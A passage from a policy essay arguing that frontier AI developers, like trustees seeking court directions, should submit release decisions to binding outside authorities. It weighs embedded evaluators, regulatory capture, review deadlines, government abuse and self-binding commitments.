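Amodei's November plan comes closest to a trustee's application for directions, because someone other than the applicant decides and the decision is binding. Under Altman and Brockman's plan, developers would restrain one another, which is much better than each one restraining itself. But all of them profit from going ahead, so the plan still fails to satisfy the maxim in *Dimes* that no one should be a judge in their own cause.

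### What embedded evaluators can do

Any authority will depend on people who can see what happens inside a company. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to admit them too. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate how fast its models were improving. The researchers attributed much of the recent speed-up to help from AI itself, a finding that might never have appeared in a system card.

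Mowshowitz thinks companies have already fallen short of their promise of employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying to arrange. He also doubts that compulsory tests will achieve much unless somebody explains how they will have consequences. He suspects that a company could easily write a risk report that met the legal requirements and revealed little.

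Embedded evaluators can make a misleading report easier to detect, because they can compare it with what they see. But if they have no power to stop anything and don't report to anyone who does, they only improve the disclosure.

### Officials who know less than the company

Amodei mentions two well-known difficulties with regulating a new technology. Regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. A technology's effects may also be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

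A regulator doesn't have to know as much as the developer, though. The judge who hears a trustee's application probably doesn't know how to repair a boiler. He needs experts on both sides, and he can refuse the application if the trustee hasn't made her case. An AI regulator could likewise put the burden of proof on the developer, so that an official who didn't understand the evidence would ask for better evidence instead of guessing.

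Amodei would also let the government license private organisations to do the testing. They could hire specialists faster than a ministry can, but if developers choose and pay their own testers, the most lenient ones may get the most work. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The regulator could avoid this by assigning the testers and paying them from a levy on developers.

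The FAA is a mixed precedent. It let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and it didn't fully understand a flight control system that later pushed two of the planes into dives, killing 346 people. The agency then grounded the plane for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the system. The power to withdraw approval works well for aircraft because regulators can still prevent more crashes after the first, but when the first failure could be an irreparable catastrophe, the initial approval has to be right.

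### Decisions that come too late

Congress can take years to act, and in June Amodei thought policymakers' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology. Regulatory approval can also be slow. By his account, a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the process, and a seven-year wait for a language model would amount to a ban.

But a legislature only has to create the power once, and an agency can then use it as fast as its staff and procedures allow. OpenAI took 27 days from its first warning about GPT-6 Astra to the start of its release, and the federal vetting framework allows up to 30, so a review of a few weeks isn't very different from what a cautious company already does. A regulator whose evaluators had followed the model during training would already know something about it when the review began.

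The law would also have to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the developer could then go ahead, an understaffed agency would end up approving everything. If the developer had to keep waiting, the agency could block a model by doing nothing. For models that have crossed a dangerous threshold, the developer should probably have to wait, but should have the right to ask a court to make the agency decide. Waiting could cost the developer some weeks of sales, while letting it go ahead could leave a public danger unexamined.

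### Rules that suit the companies

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the agency that is supposed to regulate them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, fears that Amodei's plan would let the leading companies write the rules and shut out competitors, because its rules are aimed at companies with many lawyers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column on a conservative site, claims that the outside auditors would come from a movement with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

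Depending on Anthropic's money is a good reason to disqualify an evaluator, but it doesn't justify leaving the evaluation to Anthropic, which depends on that money even more. A law could bar evaluators from holding shares in the companies they check or taking donations from them, and require them to disclose their funders.

In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha answers the charge of self-interest by noting that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them as Anthropic caught up. That is decent evidence that he means them, but it doesn't show that the rules are fair to everyone else, because a company can sincerely favour rules that happen to suit it.

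The rules would burden different companies. The 60 to 90-day wait would apply to models that greatly advance the frontier, so it would slow the leading developers most, including Anthropic, and wouldn't affect a startup that builds on other companies' models. Compulsory audits would cost small developers a larger share of their income, so an audit rule that didn't exempt modest models would protect the leaders. Amodei's June proposal reduces this problem by covering only models above a threshold of computing power, but its effect will depend heavily on where Congress sets the threshold.

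People who suspect regulatory capture agree with Amodei that self-regulation is not enough. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. They disagree over who should draft the rules. Legislators could hear the companies as witnesses and leave the drafting to people who will neither sell the models nor buy them at a discount.

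### Governments that misuse the power

Le Pogam also objects that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes pages about making AI behave and nothing about the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

An official with that power could block a company that had criticised the president, or approve a supporter's models with little scrutiny. A government might also forbid the public to use a model and then use it for surveillance. The June essay addresses some of these risks by limiting the power to the four named dangers and calling for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. It also warns that powerful AI in the wrong hands could be the ultimate tool of autocracy.

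Saunders cites the atomic bomb as a reason for caution. Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt that such a bomb was possible, but they had no control over its use. Szilárd's 1945 petition asked the United States to let Japan accept or refuse surrender terms before using the bomb. An official diverted the petition, and it never reached President Truman. Saunders concludes that nobody should give power to people or structures that can't be held accountable, which limits his own advice to seek authority.

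For AI, accountability would require a published test, written reasons for each decision and a quick appeal to a court. The authority should be able to stop a model but not take it over, and the government's own models should face the same test. These protections wouldn't prevent every abuse, but a wrongly blocked company could win its appeal and release the model a few months late.

Officials may also abuse their position by approving everything. InfoCom reports that Trump has used competition with China to argue for lighter rules and has played down wider concerns about AI. A developer that took its evidence to an authority already determined to approve would get permission without any real judgement of the evidence, and trust law wouldn't protect a trustee who had chosen a judge because he never read the papers.

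### When nobody takes the decision

Democrats will take control of both houses of the US Congress in January, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill on AI, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House's response may be chilly. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that the Democrats' victories and public concern have made a safety law more likely. But developers will have to make many decisions before any such law takes effect.

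Anthropic has promised substantial money for its legislative proposals, and Amodei has backed three bills on exports of AI chips and related technology. These efforts have some value, because a law would bind rivals too and so remove the company's best excuse for not slowing down. Someone could argue that they complete the company's duty, because a company can't legislate, and the responsibility passes to lawmakers once it has asked them to act.

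The argument resembles the case for disclosure and has the same weakness when a legislature never votes. A trustee who asks a court for directions keeps the decision until the court accepts the application, and remains in charge of the boiler in the meantime. Ojha describes Amodei as "selling rocket fuel while begging for a fire code". A fuel seller who had asked for a code would still have to store the fuel safely, or stop selling it if he couldn't.

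A company can also follow the rule it is asking for. If a rule works only when everyone obeys it, the company has some excuse for waiting, but it can immediately start assessing risks before training, as Anthropic says it has. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. But OpenAI also said it paused training in September at a "real competitive cost", so the lack of a common standard doesn't prevent a company from acting.

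Developers have somewhat more authorities to turn to than they suggest. When the European Commission discusses a serious risk with a company under the AI Act, the company can offer commitments, and Article 93 lets the Commission make them binding. A developer could use those discussions to offer more than the act requires, such as a commitment to get outside approval before it expands a model's abilities.

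Anthropic could also bind itself by contract. Amodei has promised to stop if AI can't be built safely, but Anthropic would judge whether that condition had been met. The company could instead promise to halt a training run whenever its embedded evaluators agreed that it should, and give an independent body the right to enforce the promise in court.
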